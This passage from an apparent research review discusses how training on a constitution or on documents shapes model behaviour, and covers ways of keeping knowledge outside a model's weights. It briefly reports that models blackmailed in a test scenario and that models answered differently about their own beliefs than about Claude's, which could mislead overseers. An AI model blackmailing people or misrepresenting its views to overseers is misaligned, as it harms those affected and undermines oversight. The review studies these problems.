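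The results support the view that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than showing it examples of the right action. They don't show that the model uses those reasons when it acts. The "reasoning" in the training examples was the explanation that the AI gave to the user, not its private reasoning. A model can learn to act well and to explain itself well separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition. Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less often, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its content. But training on more documents might have improved recall and behavior independently.

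After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers about their own beliefs than about Claude's. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An overseer who asks only what Claude thinks could therefore be misled about what the model will say or do when it isn't acting as Claude.

OpenAI found less benefit from a similar method. Its researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, and another on the same number about systems that chose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, science and code, but had no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good examples scored best and the copy trained on bad examples scored worst. On most of the more realistic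 tests in conversation, those two copies did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On tests in which the models acted as agents, the average scores did not differ significantly.

The two studies partly agree. In a blackmail scenario like the one Anthropic used, OpenAI's model trained on good examples also behaved better than the one trained on bad examples. The studies disagree about how far the effect reaches. The documents can't fully explain this disagreement, since OpenAI's also included the AI's reasons for its choice. But Anthropic combined its documents with safety training, whereas OpenAI left it out to isolate the documents' effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the two kinds of training add up, so documents may have a larger effect when later training builds on them.

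In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on reasons can generalise better than training on examples but still not well enough. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would act harmfully on its own initiative, and that they don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations.

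Stated principles, such as those in a model's constitution, let people read what the developers intended. People can discuss and criticise the constitution and compare the model's behaviour with it. But what the model learned from it is in the weights. If the company changes a sentence in the constitution, an existing model stays the same until someone retrains it, and even then nobody can be sure that the change will reach every situation where it should apply.

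### Keeping knowledge outside the weights

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that turning a readable document into weights does not make the weights readable. It argues that AI agents, which are models equipped with tools and memory to carry out tasks, should keep what they learn as explicit records that don't depend on any one model. People can inspect such a record, correct it without retraining anything, test it against new data and trace where it came from. Another agent can use it after the original one has been replaced.

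Suppose an agent learns that when a payment page times out, it should check the order history before trying again. Gao and colleagues would record this together with the conditions under which it holds, its sources and how well it has been tested. TEIRESIAS kept a simpler record. It stored each new rule with its author, the date and a reason, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes wondered why old rules had been added.

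Such records differ from what most agents keep now. Gao and colleagues note that agents mostly add to their memories and search them, without checking or reorganising what is there. An agent's note may record a guess as if it were an observation. People can read and delete the note, which they can't do with a guess in the weights, but they can tell it is a guess only if the note includes its source. The weights still determine what the agent writes down, when it looks up a note and how far it follows the note.

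Skills can also be kept outside the weights, as instructions or as code. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, collected about 32 million short procedures from the written reasoning of other models. Each pairs a question that came up while solving a problem with a general method for answering it. When a model starts on a new problem, an added sentence prompts it to write a search query. The system finds procedures for similar questions, inserts one into the model's reasoning, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with several procedures and prefers the shorter attempts, assuming that uncertain reasoning tends to be longer.

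Across three models and six tests in mathematics, science and coding, retrieving from this collection improved accuracy by 19.5% on average over no retrieval, and by 8.9% over a method that used the same amount of computation without retrieval. Retrieving ordinary documents often helped reasoning models little or made them worse. McCarthy's remark that a how-to book consists almost entirely of facts applies well to the collection, because it states know-how in sentences.

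People can read every procedure that the system gives to a model, but not the whole collection of about 7 billion tokens. As with MYCIN's rules, reading single entries may not reveal their combined effect. The weights also determine whether the model follows a retrieved procedure, misapplies it or ignores it.

Designers can make an outside record more binding than that. Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, discuss goal graphs, which show what has to happen before each step of a task. In the game Minecraft, for example, making a diamond axe requires diamonds, and mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. A designer can put the relevant part of the graph into the model's prompt as advice, or have a separate program check each action the model proposes and reject any that breaks the graph's order.

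With the checking program, people can read a statement that controls the behaviour by construction, as a MYCIN rule did, but only where the graph covers that behaviour. Leung and colleagues imagine a surgical procedure that requires staff to stabilise the patient and review the patient's insurance. If the graph doesn't specify the order, the checking program will allow the insurance review to come first. The graph may also contain errors. Language models can build such graphs from written instructions, but they make the same kinds of mistake about the order of steps that the graph is supposed to prevent. Leung and colleagues therefore recommend treating a generated graph as a hypothesis and having experts check it where the stakes are high. The model still chooses among the permitted actions and works out how to perform them, and that know-how stays in its weights.

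Limited memory language models, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, are designed to keep many facts in a database instead of in their weights. During pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text, these facts come with database lookups. Where a sentence gives Dante's birthplace, for example, the model learns to write a query about Dante and receives "Florence" from the database. Training does not reward the model for predicting "Florence" itself, so the model is less likely to memorise the fact. People can read the database and correct a fact by changing its entry.

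The weights still hold the grammar, the skill of writing queries, and any facts the model learned without a lookup. They also determine how the model uses what it looks up. If a model looks up a drug's side effects and leaves one out of its advice to a patient, the database entry may be correct, and reading the entry will not show why the model omitted that side effect.
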